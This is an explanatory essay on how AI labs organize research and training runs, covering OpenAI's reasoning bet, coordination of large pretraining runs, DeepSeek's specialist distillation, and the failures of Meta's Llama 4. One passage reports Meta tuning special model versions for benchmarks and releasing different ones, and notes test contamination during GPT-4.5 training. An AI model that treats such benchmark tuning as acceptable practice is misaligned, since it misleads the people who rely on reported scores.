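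Many people at OpenAI had doubts about reasoning. Chen called it a "very unpopular bet" at the time, because pretraining and post-training were working well and colleagues asked why the company should invest in something else. Hunter Lightman, who had spent most of his time at OpenAI trying to improve models at mathematics, said he was less convinced than Brown at the start. Ilge Akkaya had joined to work on robots, which she then thought were the way forward, and for a long time the reasoning approach wasn't obvious to her either.

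Even the supporters disagreed about how hard the problem would be. A Japanese blog post about the project, *OpenAIを揺るがしたreasoningモデル開発の裏側*, quotes Brown as saying he had wrongly expected it to take a long time. Sutskever agreed with him that language models needed something more, but thought it might not be that hard.

Chen gave Pachocki and Sutskever much of the credit for getting OpenAI to pursue reasoning in earnest, and said it then took a lot of steering to get the whole company behind it. The main commitment seems to date from about 2023. In July 2025 Pachocki said reasoning had been a big focus for the past two years or so, and in December Chen said the company had made the bet more than two years earlier. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many chips or people it committed. Brown said that much of the research over the years didn't work out, but that the leadership kept investing.

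The researchers also persuaded each other. Lightman recalled that Brown used his early one-to-one meetings to argue for test-time compute, asking, "Why don't we let the model think for longer?" Lightman said the team would try it and the model would get better. Brown said the team had long discussions about more deliberate ways to make a model notice its mistakes, then tried longer thinking, at least as a baseline.

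One training run changed Lightman's mind. The new model scored higher on mathematics tests than any of the specialized systems OpenAI had built. When he read its chains of thought, he saw it get stuck, write that something was wrong and go back to look for another way. He had waited a long time to see a language model do that and had come to think he never would. Pachocki said that getting this far had taken a lot of bug fixing and some insights from a couple of researchers.

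Those results didn't convince everyone. Brown spoke to someone who had left OpenAI for a competitor after the discovery but before o1's announcement, and who thought at the time that the models, then code-named Strawberry, weren't such a big deal. Other labs apparently disagreed, since McGrew said that Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had reasoning models within a few months.

So the leaders had to keep the work going for years on weak evidence. Winning people over became much easier once a model clearly worked. Without leaders willing to fund the work through setbacks, the training run that convinced Lightman might have happened much later, or at another lab.

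However, these accounts all come from people who worked on the successful project or helped to run the company's research, and they don't quite agree. McGrew remembered the roadmap as fairly obvious in 2020 to the people looking at GPT-3, whereas Chen remembered an unpopular bet. Both could be right if a few senior people were confident and most of their colleagues weren't. But hindsight makes a successful plan seem more obvious, and an executive who took a risk has a reason to emphasize how many people opposed it.

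McGrew said OpenAI spent years teaching a robot to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, and some of the ideas later helped with language models. Robotics didn't become the path Akkaya had expected. People believed in that project too, so conviction and persistence can't be what distinguished o1. Chen said failed bets at OpenAI still produce valuable write-ups, but the company presumably keeps most of them private, and podcasters rarely interview the leaders of failed projects about how confident they were.

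### Status and territory

When a respected scientist backs an idea, that is some evidence for it, because a person who has been right before is more likely to be right again. But colleagues can mistakenly count the same opinion repeatedly. If nine team leads support a project because the chief scientist does, their support adds no independent evidence that the project is good. A weak idea can gain wide support this way, and each new supporter makes it more awkward to object.

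Status can also hold back people who think differently. Chen said that experienced managers recognize promising researchers partly by a gut check, asking whether they would have had the same ideas themselves. This probably identifies many good people quickly, but it is bad at finding someone whose good idea the manager would never have had. Chen has also said that researchers can become locked into a view of how research is done as they gain experience, and the most experienced people tend to control the most chips.

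People whose position depends on the current method have a reason to defend it. Suppose the lead of the team that maintains standard attention says that the sparse version will fail on long legal documents. The objection may be self-interested and still be correct, so the best response is to test it. If the new mechanism passes and the lead accepts the result, the objection has led to a useful test. If the lead keeps raising new problems without ever naming a result that would be good enough, they are probably protecting their position.

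### The 2026 dispute over long-term research

On January 5, 2026, Jerry Tworek announced that he was leaving OpenAI. He had joined in 2019, when it had about 30 employees, according to Core Memory, a technology podcast that interviewed him a few days later. He had worked on reasoning models, the last unpopular bet to succeed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*, he led the Reasoning Models team and was part of the core group behind o1 and its successor o3.

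Tworek now wanted to work on continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new data without losing what it already knows. People close to him told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leadership had rejected his requests for more computing power and staff, and that this ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. Others familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's specific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model architecture was more promising.

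On that account, the two disagreed about science, and a chief scientist's job is to decide such questions. They may have agreed about the goal. In June, Chen described learning lessons from one task and applying them to later ones as something a lot of people were working towards. Pachocki had helped to win the argument for reasoning when colleagues said that OpenAI already had a method that worked, but in Tworek's case he preferred to build on the existing method. He could have been right both times, but when a lab refuses to fund an approach, it doesn't run the experiments that might have shown whether the refusal was a mistake.

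A different source, an unnamed person familiar with OpenAI's research ambitions, said that for people outside the central teams, "it becomes increasingly political". A former senior employee said there was some willingness in theory to do other kinds of research, but getting resources for it was so difficult that "you always felt like a second-class citizen to the main bets".

These remarks show that people outside the main projects felt badly treated. They don't show that leaders turned down good proposals because of who made them, since researchers with less promising projects would also get fewer chips and might well feel the same. Chen himself gave a little support for the stronger claim when he said, a month before Tworek left, that people were very creative in making "backroom deals" to get chips. A researcher with few friends in the central teams would presumably be worse at making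 such deals.

Chen replied that foundational research still took most of OpenAI's compute. That helps answer whether the company had abandoned long-term work, but an overall figure can't show whether proposals from different teams were judged fairly. To find out, someone would have to compare how often OpenAI approved requests from central and outlying teams when the early results were about equally good. The company could do this with its own records.

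Tworek's public explanation was more about business. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he said he wanted to do risky fundamental research and that this was no longer possible at a company that put measures such as user growth first. He thought the major labs were all developing almost the same technology and pushing their researchers towards short-term gains. In December 2025 Altman had declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google released a stronger model. A lab under that kind of pressure may refuse risky projects even if its researchers get along well.

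The Financial Times report linked two other departures to the same change in strategy. Two people said Andrea Vallone, who led model policy research, had received an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Tom Cunningham, an economist, suggested that OpenAI was moving from impartial research towards work that promoted the company. These departures don't add much support for Tworek's position, because neither complaint was about whether to fund an alternative to the main research programme.

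### Research taste

Pachocki and Tworek both had to judge an approach before the results were in. Doing so takes what researchers call taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running.

Chen has called taste "a little bit overrated". He thinks people can develop it by exactly reproducing the results of papers they admire, as he did in 2018 when he tried to match the published training curves of image models. This teaches techniques that the papers leave out. But later in the same interview, he said that researchers differ in how often they are pointed in the right direction, which is nearly the same as saying that they differ in taste. He seems to object to the idea that taste is a mysterious gift.

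Part of taste is choosing a problem of the right difficulty. Pachocki and Chen admired researchers who take a well-known problem that others consider intractable and ask exactly what stands in the way of solving it. It also helps to choose an experiment that will be informative even if it fails. In OpenAI's Dota 2 video game project, Pachocki and Sidor scaled up a simple existing algorithm, expecting it to hit a barrier that would show what a better algorithm needed. The experiment was a very good choice even though their prediction was wrong. The algorithm kept working, and they ended up spending two years scaling it.

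No study seems to have measured how much of choosing a lab's direction is taste and how much is getting other people to act. Chen describes a successful researcher as someone who has good taste, can convince others that the work is promising, and gets it into the main roadmap, but he didn't say how much each matters. The balance probably depends on the size of the experiment. Someone who can run a test on eight chips without asking anybody needs taste and hardly any persuasion. A test on thousands of chips won't run unless other people agree to it, however good the researcher's taste is.

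Persuasive ability can also hide a difference in taste. Imagine two researchers who each propose ten ideas for large tests. Four of the first researcher's ideas would work, but the lab agrees to test only five. She is equally persuasive about her good and bad ideas, so on average she gets two successes. Only two of the second researcher's ideas would work, but he persuades the lab to test all ten, so he also gets two. Their records look equal if the lab counts only successes, although he has used twice as much compute. A lab that wants to know whose judgement to trust has to track the failures and the ideas it turned down.

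Choosing the general direction was probably the easier part of developing o1. Several people believed by 2021 that models should think before answering, but it took about three more years to find a method that worked, win the company's support and release a model. Finding the method required many smaller judgements about which experiments to run and when a failure was just a bug. Getting the company to act was a separate task, and Chen's account suggests that it took a lot of work even for people as senior as Pachocki and Sutskever.

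OpenAI wrote in the second half of 2026 that people still set its research priorities and judge the results, while AI agents give them more capacity to pursue promising ideas. With that capacity, two researchers who disagree about a small experiment can often just run it, but they can't do that with a project the size of o1.

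## How teams coordinate around a training run

When a lab accepts an idea for its next main model, the idea has to work alongside the other accepted changes. Even if the sparse attention researcher has convinced colleagues and the change has passed every test so far, the lab may still drop it because it conflicts with a new data mix or is ready two weeks too late. People have to check for conflicts before the run starts and set a deadline for changes.

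### Why one model forces teams to coordinate

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from DeepSeek, illustrates how one design change can affect many parts of a training project. The larger of its two models has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. DeepSeek replaced standard attention with a mixture of two kinds that need less compute, one of them sparse. This affected the training schedule. The smaller model used ordinary dense attention for its first trillion tokens and switched to sparse attention only when the training texts reached 64,000 tokens in length. Engineers also needed a new way to split long texts across chips and a new layout for the memory that stores what the finished model has already processed.

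At the same time, DeepSeek changed two other basic parts of the model, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and the connections between layers. Each needed its own changes to the training software. An engineer working on that software would want to hear about all three plans long before they were finished.

The people who collect training data and the people who write tests also have to agree on what to keep out of the data. If material similar to a test gets into the training data, a change that only helps the model memorize will look as if it makes the model smarter. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* transcribes parts of a 2025 discussion in which OpenAI staff explained how they had trained that model. One of their best tests was how well a model predicted the company's internal code, which they knew was not public.

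Sometimes a good choice looks bad to each team separately. In *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, Patel's interview with two leaders of Google's Gemini project, Shazeer gave the example of low-precision arithmetic, which stores numbers with fewer digits so that a chip can do more calculations. The person designing the training algorithm doesn't want it because it adds risk and is irritating to work with, and says so when the chip designer asks what to build. Somebody has to consider both jobs together to see that the gain in speed is worth the irritation. Dean added that the algorithm designers are "going to have to deal" with it if the model will be three times faster.

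Because large pretraining runs are infrequent, every team wants its change in the next one. Suppose a run depends on twenty changes, and each independently has a 95% chance of being ready by the planned start date. The chance that all twenty are ready is about 36%, so a lab that waits for everyone will usually start late. To start on time, it needs an older version of each part to fall back on, and the teams have to check that the older versions still work with the new parts.

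### Testing changes alone and together

A proposal to change the main model should explain what else the change would affect, how much it is likely to help at full size and when it will be ready. The first tests need very little coordination. Shazeer told Patel that he dreams of waking up with an idea, then coding it and getting some results the same day, using a simple code base that he can copy and alter. Dean thought such an experiment might run for an hour or two.

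Researchers then try the promising changes one at a time on larger models, where some fail. This happened at DeepSeek with hyper-connections, an existing technique that widens the path carrying information between layers. Training often became unstable when DeepSeek stacked many layers, so it switched to a version with mathematical limits that stop the signal from growing as it passes through the layers.

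The next test combines the surviving changes. Patel asked how often they fail to work well together, and Shazeer answered, "It happens 50% of the time." He was answering quickly in conversation and didn't say whether he meant pairs of changes or whole bundles. Dean pointed out that most ideas never get that far because their first results are disappointing. If Shazeer's figure is even roughly right, a lab should expect trouble when it combines changes that all worked alone. In Dean's hypothetical example, a better way of feeding video into the model interacts with a new way of updating its parameters, and the two teams responsible might have had no reason to talk.

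Twenty changes make 190 pairs and more than a million possible bundles, so no lab could test every combination. Researchers instead test a few bundles and investigate when one performs worse than expected. Suppose ten changes should together save 15% of the compute, but the bundle saves only 8%. The lab can repeat the test ten times, leaving out a different change each time. If the savings improve when it leaves out sparse attention, and also when it leaves out the new data mix, those two probably clash. The tests may not settle which one to keep, because each team can show that its own change works and that the problem disappears without the other team's change.

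Even a change that combines well with others may not be worth including. Shazeer said that complexity slows a system down and adds risk, but that researchers naturally want their own inventions included. Finbarr Timbers, a researcher who was then leaving Ai2, said in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* that he had seen training recipes collapse under their own complexity "a bunch of times" because people tried to change too much at once. Someone therefore has to turn down some improvements that work, which is harder to explain to a colleague than turning down one that failed its test.

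At some point the lab has to freeze the plan for the run, after which it accepts fixes but no new features. Freezing early excludes good ideas that were nearly ready, but freezing late leaves less time to find changes that conflict, and people under pressure to finish will be tempted to skip testing the changes together. A researcher whose work just missed the date will probably ask for an exception. If the lab agrees, others will have a reason to ask too, and the engineers will have to keep repeating tests they thought they had finished.

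### Launching and watching a large run

Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* is a set of machine-made notes on the same 2025 discussion, so its direct quotations deserve more trust than its summaries. According to the notes, OpenAI began the GPT-4.5 project about two years earlier, when it knew that a large new cluster of chips was coming. The team spent about a year preparing before the main run began. In the six to nine months before the launch, the people designing the model worked much more closely with the people designing the computer systems than they had before.

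No single cluster had enough chips, which was part of the difficulty. In a passage transcribed by Lockwood, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company had to train across several clusters and bring many streams of work together in a short time. The team also did several very large trial runs to reduce the risk.

OpenAI still started the run with known problems. One speaker said, "We almost always go into a launch with a lot of unresolved issues." Waiting for a perfect system would waste computing time. If 20,000 chips sit idle for a week while engineers fix something, the lab loses 140,000 chip-days.

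During the run, people watch loss curves, which graph how badly the model predicts text as training continues. A speaker in the discussion said that when a curve looked really bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time. The speaker thought a lower rate of false alarms would mean the team wasn't watching closely enough. Each alarm takes time from people who know different parts of the system, because an odd curve could come from the data, the algorithm, the software or a broken chip.

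Broken hardware is routine at this scale. If each chip failed once every five years on average, 100 chips would have a failure about every 18 days, and 20,000 chips would have about 11 a day. The largest runs usually keep all the chips synchronized, so a single failure can stop the whole job until software or an engineer removes the bad machine and restarts from a saved checkpoint. Failures were especially common early in the GPT-4.5 run, because the hardware was new and the engineers hadn't yet learned how it failed.

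People notice a fault that stops the run, but they can miss the silent bugs that Pachocki described. Shazeer and Dean told Patel that a faulty machine or overly coarse arithmetic can also go unnoticed. The longer such a problem lasts, the more training the lab may have to discard. If a chip fails at hour 50 and the last checkpoint was at hour 48, the lab loses two hours of training. If somebody discovers at hour 50 that a bug has been corrupting the run since hour 10, the lab may have to discard 40 hours.

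While training GPT-4.5, OpenAI's team faced several problems that seemed to have different causes, and voted on where the bug might be. The explanation with the fewest votes was correct. A simple summing operation in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, went wrong in a rare situation. One engineer found the faulty line of code, and fixing it resolved all the outstanding problems. If separate teams had each investigated one symptom without sharing notes, they might have spent much longer looking for separate bugs.

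OpenAI still made changes during the run despite the freeze, and some helped more than the team had expected. Tootoonchian's colleagues could follow the estimated time to finish on a status tracker, where it fell from about two years to something manageable. He recalled that the mood changed once a few problems were gone and the run sped up.

DeepSeek automated part of this recovery work. Its runs suffered loss spikes, or sudden jumps in the model's errors, which kept recurring even after engineers returned to an earlier checkpoint. The engineers traced the spikes to extreme values in one type of layer. They limited those values directly and also built a system that detects a spike, goes back a short distance in training, and temporarily changes how the model routes tokens through those layers. The altered mode takes about 20% longer, but the system uses it only after a spike. *DeepSeek-V4*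 reports that nobody fully understands why the two methods work, so they may not prevent spikes in the next model.

One speaker said GPT-4.5 took "hundreds of people" and almost all of OpenAI's effort. Deciphr AI also reports that experience and better systems had made training a model like GPT-4 again much more manageable. Much of the coordination in the original GPT-4 project presumably went into finding out what would work at a new scale. Once people have written the software and know the answers, they have far less to discuss. Repeating GPT-4 with a small team would still be useful, but it wouldn't give OpenAI a better model than its competitors.

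### How many people have to talk to each other

Hundreds of people can't all keep each other informed, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people have 45 pairs and a hundred have 4,950.

Most organizations limit how many pairs of people need to talk by forming teams and having the leads talk to each other. With 100 people in ten teams of ten, there are 45 pairs within each team and 45 among the leads, for a total of 495. If everyone talked to everyone, there would be 4,950.

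The drawback is that members of different teams lose nearly all direct contact. Of the 4,500 pairs of people on different teams, only the 45 pairs of leads still talk directly. Suppose the sparse attention researcher notices that the new mechanism does slightly worse when several short documents are packed into one long training text. The team lead leaves this out of the weekly summary because it seems minor. Meanwhile, the data team decides to pack more short documents together to save compute. A data engineer who had heard about the researcher's result would have seen the problem at once, but neither lead knows enough about the other team's work to ask the right question.

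Information can get lost even when both leads are conscientious. If each lead passes on a given detail 80% of the time, it reaches a member of the other team only 64% of the time. The leads are likely to pass on results and dates. Doubts about a result, failed experiments and small workarounds in the code are easier to leave out, but the other team often needs these to explain a clash.

The formula exaggerates the problem in one respect, because it counts every pair of people who could talk. Most pairs in a lab have nothing important to tell each other in a given week, but it is hard to find out which pairs do. Dean told Patel that as Google grew, he lost track first of people's names and then of projects, until he was getting emails about launches he had never heard of. He then relied on knowing somebody who would know the right person.

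The Gemini team coordinates through many informal channels. Dean said he was in probably 120 chat rooms about the project, some for a handful of people on one narrow topic and others for large groups. His building has a kitchen area with about 50 desks, where people hear what their colleagues are trying and speak up if they have already tried it. An AI system could in principle read all 120 chat rooms at once, but AI agents have their own coordination failures.

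### Lambert's advice on training teams

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks the teams at the core of language-model development should stay small even as the company grows. He would put everyone in one room if they fit, because good practice changes so quickly that remote work is a disadvantage. A lab can add people more freely where teams don't need to design something together.

He advises against separating engineers from researchers too much. The engineers are building tools for a model that doesn't exist yet, and they can only learn what it will need by talking to the people planning it. Long-term research should have its own group inside the research organization, since the main team is thinking about the next model or perhaps the one after. This would protect some long-term projects from the deadline, but it could leave their supporters with less influence over what goes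 into the main model.

Lambert's examples of failure mostly involve people putting their own position ahead of the result. A team may force its way into the most important project to protect its territory. Managers may insist that everyone contribute something to the final model, even if some contributions make it worse. Senior directors may refuse to approve a release until it includes a result from their own department. Lambert predicts in Interconnects that the whole system will crumble if directors do this, because information about what a model can do has to come up from the people training it.

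He also warns against leaders ordering a technical choice that experiments don't support. These orders sometimes succeed because so many techniques work to some extent, and he worries about the precedent. OpenAI's leaders backed reasoning for years on weak evidence, but they were funding more experiments. Ordering an untested component into the main model is riskier because everyone else's work then depends on it.

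Some of this advice draws on off-the-record remarks from lab leaders whom Lambert doesn't identify, and he thanks some reviewers at leading labs without naming them. Readers can't tell how many people recommended small teams, or whether anyone from a successful lab disagreed. He also infers that certain labs have a good culture partly from how fast they release models, so their success is weaker evidence that culture matters. His advice is most convincing where a clear mechanism supports it, as with keeping the core team small.

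### What Tülu 3 measured

The Tülu 3 team concentrated on the project from mid-July until its release on November 21, 2024, a little over four months. The paper had more than 20 authors, and the project used between 100 and 600 chips at a time. The team was already familiar with two earlier versions, and Lambert estimates that a group doing this kind of work all year would have finished about a month sooner.

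The team evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints, or roughly eight a day, including weekends. Some were intermediate versions or competitors' models, but hundreds came from the team's own experimental runs. If the team ran all ten or so target tests on every checkpoint, it had about 10,000 scores to compare. A frontier lab with 200 target tests would have 200,000 scores for the same number of checkpoints.

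Scores rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Many new models came in the last few weeks before the release. Lambert considered compute the biggest bottleneck, followed by people willing to keep working through experiments on data. The hardest part was often keeping the whole team on a single goal for months. He thought such teams needed "extreme isolation" from the company's other goals.

He also said that two to four focused engineers could apply an approach like Tülu's now that it exists, and that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. The tenfold figure is a rule of thumb, but it fits OpenAI's experience with GPT-4. Tülu 3 started from Llama models that were already pretrained, so it can't show how much harder coordination becomes when hundreds of people build a new model from scratch.

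### Training specialists separately and combining them

Labs can also reduce the need for coordination by changing how they build the model. In ordinary reinforcement learning for post-training, a lab may mix mathematics, coding and agent tasks in a single run, so the mathematics team's changes affect the other teams. According to Interconnects, gains in one skill eventually start to come at the expense of another, and the teams have to argue about the mix of tasks.

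DeepSeek used a different method for its V4 models. Each team took a copy of the pretrained model and made it a specialist in one field, such as mathematics or coding. The team trained the copy on good examples from that field, then applied reinforcement learning with scores designed for the field. DeepSeek then combined the specialists into one general model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of others. According to Interconnects, there were more than ten specialists.

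DeepSeek's type of distillation is called on-policy because the general model, or student, learns from answers it generates itself. The specialist models are its teachers. Suppose the student is answering a mathematics question and gives one possible next word a probability of 80% and another 20%, while the mathematics teacher gives each 50%. The gap between them, measured by a standard formula called the reverse KL divergence, is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. It would be zero if the two agreed. Training adjusts the student to shrink this gap at each word, which provides much more detailed guidance than a single mark for the whole answer.

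With N teachers, *DeepSeek-V4* gives the quantity to minimize as w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … + w_N D_N. Each D is the gap between the student and one teacher, and each w is the weight DeepSeek gives that teacher, usually based on the teacher's importance. Someone still has to decide how much mathematics matters compared with coding, but the teams can leave most of that argument until the end, when they can see how good each specialist is.

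This makes the work much easier to divide. When ten teams share one run, there are 45 pairs of teams whose changes could clash. If each team trains its own specialist model, it can change its data, restart after a bug or finish early without stopping the other nine. Each team then has to coordinate only with whoever combines the specialists, so there are ten connections instead of 45. Timbers thought a lab could very easily expand its organization this way. Lambert suspected that the size and structure of an organization strongly affect which training method it uses, although technical papers never mention it. Ai2's own training recipe was simpler partly because a more complicated one would have meant "wrangling an org chart".

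The specialists can still be hard to combine. According to Interconnects, Nvidia had this problem with Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 2026 model that also had more than ten teachers. Teachers with substantially different training didn't merge well into one student. Nvidia suspected that differences in their early training examples had given the teachers and the student different ways of reasoning. The student then wrote answers unlike anything the teacher had learned from, and the teacher's guidance became less reliable. The problem arose because Nvidia had developed the teachers and the student in parallel, which was meant to save time.

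Teams can avoid some of this by agreeing on the starting model and the early training examples, then working separately. Nvidia also combined its teachers in two rounds, because adding some after others gave better results. Even so, Timbers thought from Nvidia's scores that the student usually remained noticeably, though not hugely, behind the specialists. He and Lambert found the table of scores hard to interpret, so this is only a rough impression. If it is right, a lab gives up a little performance in each field so that its teams can work independently.

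Other 2026 models used simpler methods. Microsoft trained three broad specialists for MAI-Thinking-1, had one model learn from their written reasoning, then gave that model a longer run of reinforcement learning. Timbers thought this was a sensible choice for a new team. The published descriptions of Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, two Chinese models, don't mention combining many teachers as DeepSeek did. Lambert cautioned that the labs' methods might be more alike than their papers suggest.

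So far, labs have mostly divided post-training this way. DeepSeek's specialists all started from the same pretrained model, whose attention, data and training software still had to work together in one enormous run. Dean told Patel that he would like to divide pretraining as well. A small group that cared about Southeast Asian languages could train its own piece and attach it to a larger model, and 100 teams around Google might improve different pieces at the same time. Shazeer liked the idea but said that training from scratch makes it easier to compare two complete runs and learn what to build next. He then said that pieces might sometimes be better even for that, because retraining one could be much cheaper than retraining the whole model. Dean said that Google would need to see evidence first, since this would be a very different way to develop Gemini.

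## How much organization explains which labs succeed

Labs differ in money, staff, data and goals as well as organization, so having the best models doesn't show that a lab is the best organized. People who describe a lab's culture also usually know how its last model did, which probably influences what they say.

### What a fair comparison would need

In an ideal test, researchers would start two labs with equal compute, equally talented staff and the same data, organize them differently, and record how long each takes to build a model of a given quality. They would have to assign the two forms of organization at random, because otherwise the better managers might all choose the same one.

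The test would also need many pairs of labs. Suppose the better form of organization wins 60% of the time, and an observer starts with no idea which form is better. One win raises the observer's confidence that the winning form is better from 50% to 60%. Three straight wins raise it only to about 77%.

Only a handful of frontier labs exist, and nobody assigns their organization at random. Their resources also depend partly on how they are organized. A lab where researchers can get chips attracts good researchers, and good models bring in money for more chips. Comparing only labs with equal talent leaves out the effect of organization on attracting or losing that talent. A fair test would give labs equal resources at the start and then let those resources change.

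### Why Google didn't build GPT-3 first

Google could easily have afforded to train GPT-3. In The Batch's *AI Transformed*, Shazeer estimated that training it took 3 × 10²³ operations at between 10⁻¹⁷ and 10⁻¹⁸ dollars each, or $300,000 to $3 million in total, not counting staff or earlier experiments. Google also had the expertise, since its researchers had developed the transformer, the type of neural network that GPT-3 uses.

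Luan blamed Google Brain's failure to build GPT-3 first on its credit market, which made it hard to gather enough chips for one large job. But Google also owned DeepMind, which ran separately. *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023), an essay by a researcher laid off from Brain, describes Brain's culture as bottom-up and DeepMind's as top-down. If the credit market had been the whole problem, DeepMind should have had a better chance of building GPT-3, but DeepMind didn't build it first either.

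The two labs did share an interest in academic recognition. *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, by a former DeepMind employee, assumes that DeepMind had the ability and resources, and explains its choice by what the lab valued. DeepMind's famous projects had clear targets, such as winning at Go or predicting protein shapes, but GPT-3 did not. Conference reviewers also often rejected engineering-heavy papers for lack of novelty. At Brain, Google for some time tied researchers' promotions to outside recognition of their work. An organization that rewards papers has little reason to spend heavily on a project that may not produce a prestigious one. This explanation fits both labs, so it is more convincing than one based on the credit market alone.

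Google's leaders may also have doubted that scaling would work. In 2019 it was far from clear whether a model trained to predict text from the internet would develop GPT-3's abilities. If they expected it to fail, a better procedure for allocating chips would have led to the same refusal. Shazeer told The Batch that he saw no end to the gains from larger models, but he said so after GPT-3, citing OpenAI's papers. Luan's recollection that Shazeer already wanted to train a trillion-parameter model is more relevant. If it is accurate, someone at Google believed in scaling but couldn't get the chips, so the organization still mattered because it determined whose beliefs decided how chips were allocated.

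Google also had less to gain commercially, because it already had a profitable search business. In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (2026), Kan, Brookhart and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis say that DeepMind had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT, but that Google blocked its release for fear of disrupting the core business. That would help explain why Google was slow to release a chatbot, but it is weaker evidence about GPT-3, because a company can train a model without selling it. OpenAI had something to prove in 2019, when many people thought it lacked a clear focus. Its bet could have failed, and people might then have praised Google's caution.

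### Meta's Llama 4 and the reorganization that followed

Meta failed with Llama 4 despite having a large cluster of chips and a popular earlier model, Llama 3. It released two Llama 4 models in April 2025 and previewed a larger one, Behemoth. Williams (2026) reports in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* that the released models did poorly on independent tests. Meta had tuned special versions for prominent benchmarks and released different ones to the public. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to Lockwood's *Llama 4*, Meta trained Behemoth on 32,000 GPUs and more than 30 trillion tokens, then abandoned it because it performed badly.

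SemiAnalysis has published a detailed explanation, *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025). This Patel is Dylan Patel, not the podcaster who interviewed Dean and Shazeer. The article blames four things:

- **Attention.** To save memory, Meta used chunked attention, which cuts a text into fixed blocks. In most layers, a token at the start of a block cannot see anything before it, so the model has trouble following a chain of thought from one block to the next. Meta apparently lacked the tests on long texts that would have exposed the problem.
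- **Routing.** Behemoth was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or "experts". Meta first let each expert choose its tokens, which keeps all the experts busy during training but works badly when the model writes one token at a time. Partway through the run, Meta switched to choosing experts for each token, and the result was worse than if it had trained that way throughout.
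- **Data.** Also during the run, Meta switched to text from its own web crawler, and the team struggled to clean it and remove duplicates.
- **Leadership.** Researchers favoured competing directions, and no leader decided between them. Some design choices went into the model without proper separate tests.

If this account is right, poor organization contributed to all four problems. Better tests before the run might have exposed the first problem, and freezing the plan might have prevented the changes halfway through. But SemiAnalysis presents its technical diagnosis as a belief, and it wrote after the failure, when any disagreement inside Meta would look like a cause.

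The same article describes a serious mistake at OpenAI. While training GPT-4.5, staff discovered that parts of their private test code had been copied from public sources, so the model had memorized some of the answers. OpenAI still finished and released the model. To blame Meta's organization, one would need to know whether Meta made more such mistakes than other labs or took longer to catch them.

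The Llama team may also have had less compute than Meta's wealth suggests. In early 2025 Meta told investors that most of its capital spending would support its core business, and Patel and colleagues say the company was "GPU-poor" per researcher before its new investments. A run on 32,000 GPUs was large, so a shortage would mainly have hurt the experiments that should have come before it.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by changing the structure, leadership and staff of Meta's AI division. In June 2025 he created Meta Superintelligence Labs, which combined Meta's existing model, product and research teams with a new lab for the next generation of models, according to a memo obtained by Fortune (2025). Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data-labelling company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run the new organization. SemiAnalysis put the typical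 offer to a recruit at $200 million over four years. Glover (2025) reported in *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* that within weeks Meta had split the division into four teams and frozen hiring.

The first results were mixed. Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored well on benchmarks. But Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg paid $14billion for Alexandr Wang's AI*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Meta employees still preferred Claude for software work. Some insiders also said the model used code and data from Llama 4, although Wang had described it as built "from scratch".

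Muse Wonder Full, which followed in October, came much closer to the leaders. It scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53. Meta had gone from an embarrassing failure to second place in that comparison in 18 months.

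The reorganization appears to have helped, but nobody outside Meta can say how much, because the company also changed its leaders, staff and chips at about the same time and trained the new models at a gigawatt-scale data centre. Benchmark scores also deserve some suspicion after Llama 4. Williams thought Muse Spark's scores overstated its practical value. He predicted that Meta's "metrics-obsessed culture" might help it catch up but would be a poor guide once it was near the frontier. That seems plausible, because a lab that is behind can aim at its rivals' scores, whereas OpenAI had no existing score to aim at when it built GPT-3.

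### What DeepSeek achieved with less

DeepSeek is a much smaller company than Google or Meta, yet by mid-2025 it had taken the lead in open-weight models (those anyone can download) from Meta. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3, its December 2024 model, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Meta used about 16 times as many chips for its Behemoth model. The H800 also had slower connections between chips than Nvidia's standard version, because Nvidia designed it to comply with American export rules.

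These figures make DeepSeek look more efficient than it probably was. Behemoth was a larger model, and DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier research and experiments. If DeepSeek divided its compute as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI did in 2024, its whole research effort used about ten times the compute of its final runs.

DeepSeek also benefited from other labs' work. It used Google's transformer, and it released a reasoning model after OpenAI had shown with o1 that the approach worked. If Lambert is roughly right that repeating well-documented work takes a tenth of the resources, a follower could keep up without being better organized than the leader.

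DeepSeek's change to its attention mechanism is stronger evidence for good organization. Its larger V4 model was nearly as big as Meta's Behemoth, which had about 2 trillion parameters, and learned from a similar amount of text. Both labs replaced standard attention with a mechanism that needs less compute. DeepSeek adapted its training software to the new design, whereas Meta, according to SemiAnalysis, committed to chunked attention without the tests it needed. DeepSeek seems to have been better at making its teams' work fit together, though it also had about another year of published research to learn from. The two runs may also have used different amounts of compute despite the models' similar total sizes, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

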